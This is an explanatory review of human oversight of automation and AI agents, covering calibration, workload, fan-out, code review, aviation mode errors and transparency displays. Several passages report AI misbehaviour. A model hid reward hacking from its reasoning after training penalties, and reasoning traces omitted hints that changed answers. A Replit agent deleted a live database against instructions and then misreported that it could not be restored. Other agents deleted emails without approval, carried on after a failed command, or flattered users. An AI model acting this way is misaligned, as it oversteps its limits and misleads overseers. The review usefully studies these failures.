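LookOut's designers found that people took longer to be ready for scheduling help when a message was long, so LookOut waited longer before offering it for those messages. If the user ignored the offer, LookOut withdrew. When it couldn't determine the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user, which is often better than guessing or asking.

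#### When the probabilities are wrong

The rule takes the AI's probability as given, so it works only if that probability is well calibrated: when the AI assigns a probability of 0.98, the user should want the action in about 98 cases out of 100. Suppose she actually wants it in only 80. The AI still acts every time, because 0.98 is above the threshold of 0.96. Its probability implies an expected total of 90 over the 100 cases, but the 80 right actions are worth 80 and the 20 wrong ones are worth −80, so the actual total is 0. Asking every time would have earned 80 and doing nothing would have earned 20, so the AI chose the worst of the three options even though it followed the rule exactly.

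Too little confidence does less harm than too much in this example. If the AI estimates a 0.9 probability that the user wants an action, when the user actually wants it in 99 cases out of 100, it asks every time and earns 80 instead of the 95 it would earn by acting. As long as asking leads to the right choice, the loss can never exceed the penalty for asking.

That condition is easy to break. A user who gets too many questions may start to approve everything without reading, so that asking only delays the action. At a probability of 0.9, asking such a user is worth 0.3, less than the 0.5 from acting without asking. Making an AI ask more often can therefore reduce safety, even when the designer meant to increase it.

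### When AI agents escalate to a person

An AI agent escalates when it stops and passes a decision to a person. This is a form of adaptive automation, since the agent lowers its own level of automation. Many coding agents are also adaptable, because users can decide which actions need their approval. In Anthropic's figures on Claude Code, users appear to move from guidance towards delegation as they gain experience.

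Horvitz's rule gives a reasonable first answer to when an agent should escalate. An agent needs only moderate confidence to edit a file if it can restore the old version, and it needs to be almost certain before deleting the only copy of a database. But with a threshold of 0.996, a difference of a few errors in a thousand decides whether the agent acts or asks. Checking whether an agent is that well calibrated takes hundreds of similar cases, and collecting them would risk permanent mistakes. This is another reason to require approval for every irreversible action, however confident the agent is.

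Calibration is also harder for agents than it was for LookOut. LookOut made one kind of prediction, learned from about 1,000 sorted messages, and could detect afterwards whether the user had opened her calendar. An agent makes many kinds of decisions, often in software it hasn't worked on before, and its user may not discover a mistake for weeks.

An agent may also fail to escalate because it has not detected a problem. An agent with a false record of its own work, like the coding agent that reported adding a missing check, has no reason to ask for help, just as a car that doesn't detect that it has reached its limit sends no takeover request. So some triggers should be outside the agent, such as software that blocks certain commands until a person approves them, or tests that the agent can't edit.

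When an AI agent escalates a decision to a person, she needs time to understand the situation, like a driver who has just looked up from a tablet, but the agent can usually wait for her. It can shorten the wait by telling her what it plans to do, what it is unsure about and what she won't be able to undo. It can also make the change on a separate copy first, so that she can inspect the result before she decides.

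## When does working with AI overload or underload people?

One coding agent waiting for an answer adds little to a developer's workload, but if she runs six, she may come back from lunch to four questions and two finished pieces of work to review. The night operator of an automated plant has the opposite problem, because nothing has required her to act for hours.

Automation often changes people's work instead of removing it, and much of the change is from doing tasks to checking them. Suppose a developer writes six changes a day, each taking an hour to write and 15 minutes to review. If agents write the changes, she spends an hour and a half reviewing them. If her employer then expects 24 changes a day, she spends six hours reviewing, as long as she used to spend writing.

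Automation can also move work from quiet periods to busy ones. Earl Wiener, who studied airline cockpits in the 1980s, called this "clumsy automation". A flight computer saves pilots effort while they are cruising and have little to do anyway. But if a controller changes their runway during the descent, they have to reprogram the computer when they are busiest.

In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers who regularly ran several coding agents at once, typically three. They often did this to use time they would otherwise spend waiting. One developer who ran five or six agents reported "pretty much always answering questions from the machine".

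### How researchers measure workload

The usual measure of workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, their effort and frustration, and how well they think they did. In the full version, they also choose which scale mattered more in each of the 15 possible pairs, and these choices set each scale's weight. The questionnaire is still a standard. *Synthetic TLX* (2026), for example, used people's answers to judge whether language-model agents could forecast human workload.

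A single workload rating at the end of a session hides the peaks, because a pilot who was bored for 55 minutes and overwhelmed for five may give the same middling score as one who was steadily busy. People's ratings also can't account for mistakes they didn't notice. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent and felt confident while missing silent defects.

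Researchers can also measure people's spare attention by giving them a secondary task. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, suggest asking an operator who is guiding a robot through a wood to count the birds nesting in the trees. If she counts more birds with a new control panel and the robot arrives no later, the panel takes less of her attention. But counting takes attention too, and an operator who has stopped checking her robot will also count a lot of birds.

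Physiological signs such as heart rate, pupil size and brain activity can show peaks in mental workload as they happen, without giving the person an extra task. But they also respond to things other than mental work. Pupils react to light, and the heart speeds up with fear or exercise. Eye trackers can record where a person is looking, but Olsen and Goodrich point out that this doesn't show whether she is concentrating on the robot or daydreaming.

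### How many agents can one person oversee?

Olsen and Goodrich call this number the fan-out. They estimate it from the neglect time, which is how long an agent can work acceptably without attention, and the time that each interaction takes:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose an agent can work alone for 12 minutes and then needs three minutes of attention. While it works, its supervisor can attend to four others for three minutes each, so she can oversee five agents in total. If checking an agent's work takes six minutes instead, she has time for only two others and can oversee three in total.

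Making agents more independent raises the fan-out only if it doesn't also make them harder to instruct. A brief that takes ten minutes to write and lets the agent work for 30 minutes gives a fan-out of four, which is worse than five. Playbooks and goal-level commands can help by shortening the instructions.

The "plus one" is the agent that the supervisor is dealing with. It counts as a working agent only if it keeps working in the meantime, as a car keeps moving while its driver steers. A coding agent that has stopped to wait for an answer isn't working, so only four of her five agents are working at any moment.

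#### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that each agent needs attention exactly when the supervisor is free. In reality, several may need her at once and then none for a while. The table shows the results of a standard queueing model in which both times vary at random (exponentially distributed) around the same averages of 12 and three minutes.

| Agents | Share of her time in use | Average wait for her attention | Interactions per hour |
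|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55% | 1.4 min | 11 |
| 5 | 80% | 3.7 min | 16 |
| 8 | 97% | 9.8 min | 19 |

With five agents, the supervisor is idle a fifth of the time, but an agent that needs her still waits almost four minutes on average. Going from five to eight agents raises her output by about a fifth and more than doubles the wait. The wait matters more for a drone, which burns fuel in the meantime, than for a coding agent, which loses only time.

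Interactions also get longer as the number of agents grows. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* divides an interaction into choosing which robot needs attention, remembering what it was doing, deciding what to do, and giving the command. With more robots, the operator has more to choose from and more situations to remember. If each additional agent adds half a minute to every interaction, the estimate of five drops to three.

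Measuring neglect time without a human operator also introduces error. Olsen and Wood first timed simulated robots until they got stuck, but the results were consistently too high because real users redirected a robot early when they saw it heading for a dead end, or gave it shorter tasks when they didn't trust it. Olsen and Wood switched to activity time, which runs from one command until the robot stops making progress or gets a new command.

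Simultaneous failures cause longer waits than ordinary queues. If five drones need help at once because of fog, the last has to wait 12 minutes while the pilot deals with the others. An average doesn't show this delay because it is calculated as if the drones' problems were unrelated.

The estimate also depends on what counts as checking. Long and colleagues cite figures of 140 to 200 lines of code a minute for AI agents and 20 to 40 lines a minute for people reading with concentration. An agent that wrote 140 lines a minute for only three of its 12 minutes would produce 420 lines, and someone reading 40 lines a minute would need ten and a half minutes to read them. By the formula, that person could oversee two such agents, so anyone who runs six is probably not reading most of the code.

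Reported fan-out, the number of robots per person, ranges from less than one, where two or three people operate a single robot, to 12 or even 16. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) reports a new model that is more accurate than the common ones based on neglect time. The simple formula is most useful for showing that long checks reduce the number of agents a person can oversee, and is much less reliable as a staffing rule.

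### When output outruns review

The best record of this at a real company comes from He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*. They followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change, which a colleague usually reviews before it is merged.

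Developers who were active for at least three months (564 people) produced an average of 44.3 pull requests a month by April 2026, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The firm's total output grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of people reviewing grew only 1.5 times.

| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per reviewer | 1 (baseline) | 2.0 times as many |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
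| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |
| Median length of a change | 35 lines | 61 lines |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Reviewers' capacity for detailed review seems to have stayed about the same, and they approved the additional changes without comment or left them to software. People who are short of time may also rely on the AI too much.

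The firm has no clear sign of damage so far. The share of changes that developers later had to reverse did not rise, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But reversals don't capture every defect, or code that will be hard to maintain in two years. The study is also observational, since developers chose when to start using AI. The firm had unusually favourable conditions, including unlimited AI budgets.

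Other studies mostly support this. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8 per cent of 239 respondents reported having more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers said the size and number of AI-driven changes strained their attention and led to shallow or missed reviews.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that develop AI or run AI projects. People reviewed about 80 per cent of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, but under 30 per cent of those from developers who ran fleets of agents. Agents explain at most part of that gap, because the same kind of developer had only about half of their changes reviewed in early 2024, before such agents were in use.

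### The load of supervising several agents

Review records don't show how hard the supervisor is working. Long and colleagues tested this more directly with 16 developers at Microsoft, who each worked on two sets of six small programming tasks for up to 20 minutes. For one set they used their ordinary tools, and for the other they also had ParallelPilot, which helps plan the work and shows what every agent is doing.

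| | Ordinary tools | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Most agents in use at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Mental effort of tracking agents (1–7) | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Noticing when agents finished or needed input (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Feeling in control (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 (not a significant change) |

Developers therefore handled more agents with less effort, which suggests that much of the load came from keeping track of them. But the Microsoft researchers were testing a tool they had built, the tasks were short, and nobody had to review code, which is what overwhelmed reviewers in He and colleagues' study. Participants also didn't feel significantly more successful at redirecting agents.

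There is less evidence about longer work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) studied 17 developers, but the developers gave their agents fairly small tasks, so watching in real time was optional. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that users often can't keep up with an agent in real time.

A survey by the consultancy BCG and the University of California, Riverside, also covered work outside software. It questioned 1,488 full-time US workers, and 14 per cent of those who used AI said they had experienced this kind of mental fatigue, according to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that workers whose AI use required a lot of oversight put in 14 per cent more mental effort and had 19 per cent more information overload. These figures are self-reported, and a survey can't establish the cause. Demanding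 jobs may simply involve more oversight.

### Too little to do

Experimental evidence from the 1940s supports Bainbridge's warning that people can't watch effectively for much more than half an hour. Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist, wanted to know why radar operators missed submarines. He had people watch a pointer move around a blank clock face in small steps, one per second, and press a key whenever it made a double step. There were 12 double steps in each half hour. People missed roughly 15 per cent of them in the first half hour and more than 25 per cent in each of the next three.

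Most jobs are less dull than watching Mackworth's clock, and researchers still disagree about how much of this decline in vigilance occurs in real work. "Underload" may also be a misleading name for the problem, because a monitoring job can apparently give people too little to do and still tire them. Joel Warm and colleagues argued in 2008 that this kind of monitoring is hard and stressful, citing, among other evidence, the high workload ratings people give it on the NASA-TLX.

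Rare faults are harder to catch even when people are actively searching for them. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures, much as airport staff look for weapons in luggage. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only one picture in 100 did.

Suppose the same rates held for someone checking an AI's work. She would miss 35 errors in every 1,000 cases if the AI were wrong half the time, and three if it were wrong once in 100 cases. The more reliable AI is still much safer. But a manager who assumed she would still miss only 7 per cent of errors would expect her to miss fewer than one, and so would overestimate how much safety her checking adds.

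The National Academies committee says people are most likely to miss events that are rare, unexpected, inconspicuous and away from the centre of their vision. A fault in one of six agents can easily have all four characteristics if that agent's window is behind the others.

### How the load differs between the modes

| Mode | Where the load comes from | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Long quiet periods, sudden demands, and more checking with each agent | Experiments on monitoring, takeovers and parallel agents; company records of review |
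| Teammate | Informing the partner, answering it and clearing up misunderstandings | Experiments, but few that measure the human's workload |
| Limiter | Very little until it intervenes | Mostly the design of the systems and accident reports |

A supervisor can be both underloaded and overloaded in a single shift. Monday's pilot may watch an uneventful search for two hours, then have to take over when her drone loses its way.

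An AI teammate keeps the person busier, so underload is less likely, but communication takes effort. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites a study in which collaboration between users and agents improved results, though communication problems added steps when the users were simulated. In *CooperBench*, coding agents also spent part of their effort on messages. Neither result shows how tired a person would be after a day of working with an AI teammate.

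A limiter needs no instructions and doesn't prompt the user for input, so it should add little to the workload of someone who stays within its limits, though this is an inference rather than an experimental result. But when a limiter is wrong, the workload can rise suddenly, as it did for the crew of Lion Air 610.

### Do the remedies work?

Using fewer agents is the simplest remedy for overload. In the queueing example, going from five agents to three cuts the average wait from 3.7 minutes to 1.4 but reduces output by about a third. Simulations of robot teams also suggest that teams with some spare capacity can do better than teams working at or near their limit. Direct evidence from people is more limited. BGR's *New Study Shows What AI Is Really Doing To Your Brain* reports that workers in the BCG survey felt more productive with up to three AI tools and less productive with a fourth,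 but tools differ from agents, and workers may misjudge their own productivity.

People's own sense of their limit is also a weak guide. In *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025), drone operators believed they could manage 7.54 drones with an AI adviser and 6.83 without one, but these figures measure their confidence rather than how many drones they could manage.

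Batching means an agent saves its less urgent questions and asks them together. If it takes a minute to remember what the agent was doing and two minutes to answer each question, four separate questions take 12 minutes and a batch of four takes nine. In the closest experiment, which was about email, Kostadin Kushlev and Elizabeth Dunn (2015) found that people felt less stressed in a week when they checked it only three times a day. Email rarely gets worse while it waits, but an agent may build an hour of work on a wrong guess before it asks. Batching finished code could also backfire, since developers already say large changes get shallow reviews.

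Some experimental evidence supports better alarms. Developers using ParallelPilot noticed much more often when an agent had finished or needed them. But detecting a fault is harder than detecting that an agent has finished, and when faults are rare, most alarms are false. Suppose an alarm catches 95 per cent of faults but also goes off in 5 per cent of cases without one. If one case in 100 has a fault, 1,000 cases produce about ten real alarms and 50 false ones. Reducing false alarms would therefore help more than making alarms louder. The committee adds that showing people more of what an AI is doing helps only once they are looking at it.

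These three remedies don't help much when someone has too little to do. Mackworth found that people kept up their performance if they alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest, which is practical when there are enough people to share the job. Periods of manual work can also help. The committee cites a 2004 experiment by Kaber and Endsley in which the level of automation mainly affected situation awareness, while the time people spent under automation mainly affected their workload. To change workload, a designer may therefore do better to change the schedule of automation than its level.

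Buyers can also choose agents that need less checking, but they can't identify them by accuracy alone. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, one needed human review of 29.6 per cent of its work and the other 39.2 per cent, about a third more work for the reviewers.

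## Why do people misunderstand what the AI is doing?

In 1989, Earl Wiener reported that pilots in highly automated cockpits most often asked three things about the computer: what is it doing, why did it do that, and what will it do next? The questions correspond roughly to Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. A person can go wrong at any of them, as Monday's pilot might with her drone:

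| Question | Level of awareness | What the pilot gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| What is it doing? | Perception | She believes the drone is searching, but it has switched to flying home |
| Why is it doing that? | Comprehension | She sees it flying home and assumes it is short of fuel, but it has lost its radio link |
| What will it do next? | Projection | She expects it to circle when it gets there, but it lands |

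A clearer label on her screen would correct the first mistake but might do nothing for the other two.

### Mode error and the Strasbourg crash

A person makes a mode error when they do something that would be right if the machine were in a different state. Typing a password with caps lock on is a harmless example.

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 was approaching Strasbourg on autopilot. The captain had planned to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees. The autopilot could follow either an angle or a vertical speed. Pilots set both with the same knob, read both in the same window and switched between them with a button. The planned descent would have appeared as "-3.3" in angle mode, while "-33" in vertical speed mode meant a descent of 3,300 feet per minute.

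The aircraft descended at 3,300 feet per minute and hit a mountain about 45 seconds later, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. At a typical approach speed of 145 knots, an aircraft on a 3.3-degree descent loses about 850 feet per minute, so this one was descending almost four times as fast as planned.

*Airbus A320-111*, an accident summary from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, reports that investigators considered a mix-up between the modes "quite probable" but could not prove it. They thought a fault in the control unit was very unlikely.

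The French Commission of Investigation's *Recommendations Relating to the Ergonomics of the Aircraft-Crew Interface* (2022), an English version of findings from the 1990s, criticises both the crew and the design. The pilots had not cross-checked the descent, and the commission could not rule out similar lapses even in well-trained crews. It thought the control made the modes easy to confuse. Labels showed the active mode, but in small characters that a pilot had to look at directly and interpret. The navigation screen drew the route as a map, but no display drew the descent or the high ground below it. Airbus later changed the window to show all four digits of a vertical speed, so that "-33" became "-3300".

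The display was one of several problems. The crew had to change their approach at short notice, hardly communicated, and concentrated on lining up with the runway. They had 162 and 61 hours of relevant experience, according to the Commission of Investigation's *Steps Taken and Additional Recommendations* (2022). The aircraft also had no ground proximity warning system. Air Inter had decided against the early versions partly because they gave so many false alarms.

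Other crews had made the same mistake. *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness* (Johnson and Pritchett, 1995) describes approaches to Gatwick in 1988 and San Diego in 1990 in which the pilots intended a three-degree descent but the autopilot was following a vertical speed. Both crews recovered in time.

Johnson and Pritchett then reproduced the error in a simulator at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They told 12 airline pilots that the study was about landing in poor visibility. On the fourth approach, an experimenter acting as co-pilot selected vertical speed instead of the angle the pilot had asked for. Ten of the 12 did not catch the descent until well below the correct path, and four of those took no action before hitting the simulated ground.

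The descent worried all 12 participants, but only one recognized that the autopilot was in the wrong mode. Some asked for speed brakes or a shallower angle, which would not have corrected the mode. They could see what the aircraft was doing but didn't know what the autopilot was doing. None of them had flown an A320, and someone else had selected the mode, so the experiment can't show how often a trained A320 crew would miss the error.

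### Air France 447

The Strasbourg crew probably missed a mode they had selected themselves. On Air France flight 447, the aircraft changed its own mode.

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic at 35,000 feet when ice crystals probably blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight computers switched from "normal law" to "alternate law", which are two sets of rules for turning a pilot's stick movements into movements of the aircraft. Alternate law lacks Airbus's usual protection against stalls, so pulling the stick all the way back could now stall the aircraft.

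The pilot flying raised the nose. According to the BEA, France's air accident investigation authority, the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and lost speed. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and he kept making nose-up inputs. The crew never diagnosed the stall. The aircraft hit the sea a little over four minutes after the autopilot had disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

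At least one of the pilots had noticed the change of mode. Eleven seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the other co-pilot said they had lost the speeds and then mentioned "alternate law protections". But nobody acted on the new mode's most important consequence, which was that pulling back on the stick had become dangerous.

The recordings can't show whether the pilot flying was still relying on the stall protection, and the BEA doesn't claim in its summary of the causes that he was. The Flight Safety Foundation says the crew either thought the stall warnings were false or mistook the aircraft's shaking for a sign that it was flying too fast. A pilot who thought the computers would prevent a stall would have had some reason to doubt the warnings.

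The warning was also confusing. It stopped when the computers began to reject the measured speeds as invalid, although the aircraft was still deeply stalled. When the pilot later correctly pushed the nose down, the speeds became valid again and the warning came back. A pilot judging his actions by the alarm would have concluded that pushing the nose down was making things worse.

### How well do pilots understand their autopilots?

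Accidents are too rare to show how common such misunderstandings are. In the early 1990s, Nadine Sarter and David Woods of Ohio State University tested 20 airline pilots in a Boeing 737 training simulator. Fourteen had an average of about 1,000 hours' experience in automated cockpits, and six were finishing their training on the aircraft. Each flew for an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco while the researchers introduced problems and asked questions at quiet moments.

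Most pilots handled routine tasks well, such as changing the route or entering a holding pattern. They did much worse on less familiar ones:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Abort a take-off at 40 knots with the automatic throttle on | 16 of 20 did not mention switching the throttle system off, although it would have pushed the power back up |
| Predict the two main mode labels during take-off | 5 of 20 named both |
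| Say at what height the go-around mode becomes available | 5 of 20 knew |
| Leave the approach mode once the aircraft is following the landing signals | 3 of 20 knew all three ways, and 7 knew none |

The researchers also switched off the signal that guides the aircraft's descent to the runway. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, even though they were looking at the right display, because the only sign was that some symbols had disappeared.

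Sarter and Woods blamed weak feedback from the displays and gaps in the pilots' understanding of how the modes worked. Each problem makes the other worse, since a pilot who can't see what the automation did can't learn from it. Some pilots could recite a fact about a mode but not use it when they needed it. The researchers chose tasks they expected to cause trouble, so the failure rates don't apply to ordinary flying. In their later simulator study, pilots still made mode errors on the more advanced A320.

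In another study, described in *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000), researchers tracked the eyes of 20 Boeing 747-400 pilots during a one-hour simulated flight to find out whether they looked at the mode labels. The researchers sometimes changed a label artificially to see whether the pilots noticed. The pilots watched basic information such as speed and height far more than the labels. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected was active, or missed a change the system had made by itself. Sometimes they looked at a label without working out what it meant for the aircraft.

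This is a reasonable way to fly most of the time, since height and speed keep an aircraft safe. It fails when two modes look the same for the first few seconds and then diverge.

### What a learning system adds

An autopilot has a fixed number of modes, and pilots can normally study them in a manual, although Boeing left MCAS out of its manual. Nobody can write a complete manual for a large language model, because its developers don't specify its behaviour case by case.

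Users have to guess what an AI can do from what they have seen it do. Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan (2024) collected about 19,000 examples of such guesses across 79 tasks. People generalised in consistent ways, as they would about a person. Someone who answers a hard physics question can usually do simple arithmetic, but a language model that answers the same question may not. When the stakes were high, more capable models could do worse than less capable ones on the questions people chose to give them, because people trusted them with questions they could not answer reliably.

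#### Can a model explain itself?

A user can ask a language model why it did something, which a pilot can't do with an autopilot. But the answer is also generated text, and it may not describe the process that produced the behaviour.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it instead described the method children learn at school, adding the ones and carrying the 1.

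Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives a supervisor more to check. Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues (2025), also at Anthropic, tested how complete this reasoning was by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, it appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning only 25 per cent of the time and in DeepSeek R1's 39 per cent of the time.

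Reasoning can still be useful evidence. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that a model is less able to hide its reasoning when a task is too hard to do without writing the steps down. By contrast, a model can use a hint in a multiple-choice question without writing any such steps. But training can make the reasoning less informative. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) penalised a model whenever its reasoning showed that it was cheating on coding tasks. After enough of this training, the model still cheated, but its reasoning no longer showed it. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, had become harder to monitor.

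#### When a better AI makes a worse team

A user who has learned where an AI fails may have to relearn this after an update. Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, and its user has learned to recognise the 20 it gets wrong. She follows it in the 80 and decides the other 20 herself, getting 18 right. An update then raises the AI's accuracy to 85%, but it now fails in ten of the cases where she had learned to trust it.

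| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 80 | 85 |
| Right in the 80 cases where she follows it | 80 | 70 |
| Right in the 20 cases she decides herself | 18 | 18 |
| Team | 98 | 88 |

Although the AI now gets five more cases right, the team gets ten fewer right. The new version gets 15 of the 20 difficult cases right, but she no longer consults it on those.

Gagan Bansal, Besmira Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, found this effect in an experiment with online workers who used an AI's advice to spot defective objects. They proposed a measure of how compatible an update is with what users have learned:

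compatibility = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version got right

In the example above, it is 70 ÷ 80, or 87.5 per cent. They also tested ordinary machine-learning methods on data about reoffending, hospital deaths and credit risk, and found that retraining did not reliably produce compatible updates. Penalising new errors during training improved compatibility but sometimes reduced accuracy.

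The result comes from an older kind of AI that made only one type of decision, with errors that followed a pattern simple enough for people to learn. Later researchers have found similar regressions in language models. Jessica Echterhoff and colleagues at Apple (2024) developed a training method that removed up to 40 per cent of the new errors introduced by one model update. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou reported that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones had fallen from 84 to 51 per cent in three months. Critics replied that this change in behaviour did not necessarily mean the model had lost an ability, but the distinction hardly matters to a user who relied on the old behaviour.

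An update can also change how a model responds to its users. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model too flattering. Developers can often keep using a fixed version of a model, but only until the provider retires it. There is little direct evidence on how much language model updates reduce the performance of people working with them. Any loss would be smaller for people who never learned where the old version failed.

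### What users wrongly assume about AI agents

An agent can act on a user's files and accounts, so misunderstanding it can cause immediate damage. Three documented misunderstandings involve an agent's permissions, its memory and its progress.

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from the company Replit. He had told it to make no further changes without his permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. His instruction was only text, and nothing in the software enforced it. The agent then wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the database. Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones, so that part of the protection no longer depended on the agent following instructions.

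An instruction may still be visible on the user's screen after the model has stopped receiving it. Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, described such a case in February 2026. She had asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest emails to delete but to wait for her approval. This had worked on a small test inbox, but on her real inbox the agent started deleting messages, and she had to run to her computer to stop it. She thought the size of the inbox had triggered compaction, in which the software replaces earlier parts of a long conversation with a summary to save space, and that the summary had left out her instruction.

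The case about progress also dates from July 2025, when Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, asked Google's Gemini command-line agent to move some files into a new folder. By his account, the command to create the folder failed, but the agent continued as if it had worked. Its next commands overwrote the files one after another. A user reading the agent's updates would have believed the job was going well, because the updates reflected the agent's error.

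These are users' own accounts of single incidents, so they don't show how often agents fail like this, but they do suggest what to check. A user can check an agent's permissions by looking at which accounts and commands it can reach, and its progress by looking at the files themselves. Its memory is harder to inspect, which is another reason to enforce important rules outside the agent.

### Shared situation awareness

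When a human and an AI work as teammates, each needs some of what the other knows. The National Academies committee uses Endsley's definition of shared situation awareness, which is the degree to which team members have the same awareness of the things they both need to know. A pilot and her AI wingman, for example, both need to know where each of them will turn next. She doesn't need to know the wingman's engine temperatures unless they affect what it can do.

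Endsley (2018), in *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction*, lists what the human and the AI should share, including their goals, who has which task, their plans, how well each can do its part, and what each is about to do.

Other researchers doubt that teammates need the same picture of the situation. In *Agent Teaming Situation Awareness (ATSA)*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2023) favour a theory in which each member holds its own view, the views only have to be compatible, and members exchange what the others can use. This differs less from Endsley's position than it seems to, since Endsley doesn't ask members to share everything either. But Gao and Xu's theory suits an AI better, because its sensors and methods may be so different from a person's that an identical picture is impossible.

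*Unraveling Human–AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2025) applies the three levels of awareness to the AI as well as the human, and adds that a team needs both clear roles and the freedom to change them. Both frameworks are proposals that researchers still have to test.

### Do transparency displays help?

A transparency display shows a person how an AI system is working. In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed arranging such displays in three layers, which match Wiener's questions. For Tuesday's wingman, the layers might read:

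1. Goals and actions: turning left to search behind the north ridge.
2. Reasoning: the ridge blocks your radar.
3. Projection: back beside you in 40 seconds, unless the cloud gets lower.

The Strasbourg commission had recommended that cockpits show the vertical path together with high ground and safe altitudes, which is similar to the third layer. A pilot who has misread the mode can still see from such a display that she is heading for a mountain.

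In 2016, Joseph Mercado and colleagues tested layered displays with people managing several uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, an AI recommended two plans, and its first choice was wrong in three out of eight missions. People chose better when the display included the AI's reasoning, and better still when it also included projections. They took no longer to decide and their workload did not rise, whereas in some earlier studies more transparency had improved performance but also slowed people down and increased their workload.

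Koen van de Merwe and colleagues (2022) reviewed 17 experiments and found that extra information about what the AI was doing generally improved situation awareness and performance, usually without adding workload when people were supervising an AI or responding to its proposals. This agrees with Tatasciore and colleagues' finding that fuller explanations made people more accurate. The results varied with the task and with how well designers had built the information into the main display. A line on the map showing where the drone will fly is probably more useful than a separate window full of reasons.

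Most of these experiments used simulated agents whose explanations were true by design. A language model's second layer may contain plausible but incomplete reasoning, which the display can't correct. The first and third layers are easier to verify because a person can compare them with what the AI does.

### When the AI misreads the person

An automated system can also act on a mistaken signal of what people want. In April 1994, the co-pilot of China Airlines flight 140 was landing an Airbus A300 at Nagoya in Japan when he accidentally pressed a lever that put it into go-around mode, which makes the aircraft climb away from the runway. The crew still wanted to land and pushed the nose down, while the autopilot adjusted the tail to bring it up. The aircraft stalled and crashed, killing 264 of the 271 people on board. The crew had made a mode error, but the autopilot was also following an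 accidental command, and its design did not take into account the pilot pushing against it.

A machine can also be wrong about a person's state. In 2018, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a barrier in Mountain View, California, and its driver died. US investigators concluded that a game on his phone had probably distracted him. To monitor his engagement, the car relied partly on the force of his hands on the steering wheel, which the investigators considered a poor measure of attention. A camera that tracks the driver's eyes measures attention more directly, but it still misses daydreaming.

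Training can cause the same problem. Micah Carroll and colleagues (2019) trained AI agents to play a cooperative cooking game with copies of themselves. The agents did well with their copies and much worse with people, because they had learned to expect partners to play as they did. Agents trained with a model of human play did better with people.

The National Academies committee still lists as open questions whether an AI that monitors its human teammate improves the team's results and which signs it should use. Chen and colleagues later extended their layered model so that information passes in both directions between human and AI. An autopilot built this way could display "going around" when it infers that the pilot intends to do so, and let her cancel it with one button. She would still have to notice the message during a landing, when she has little attention to spare.

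## When do people trust the AI too much or too little?

Monday's pilot may understand exactly what her drone is doing and still have to decide whether to believe it. If it has searched the north slope and reports that nobody is there, she could accept a wrong report and send the rescuers away from the hikers, or reject a correct one and lose an hour of daylight searching an empty slope again.

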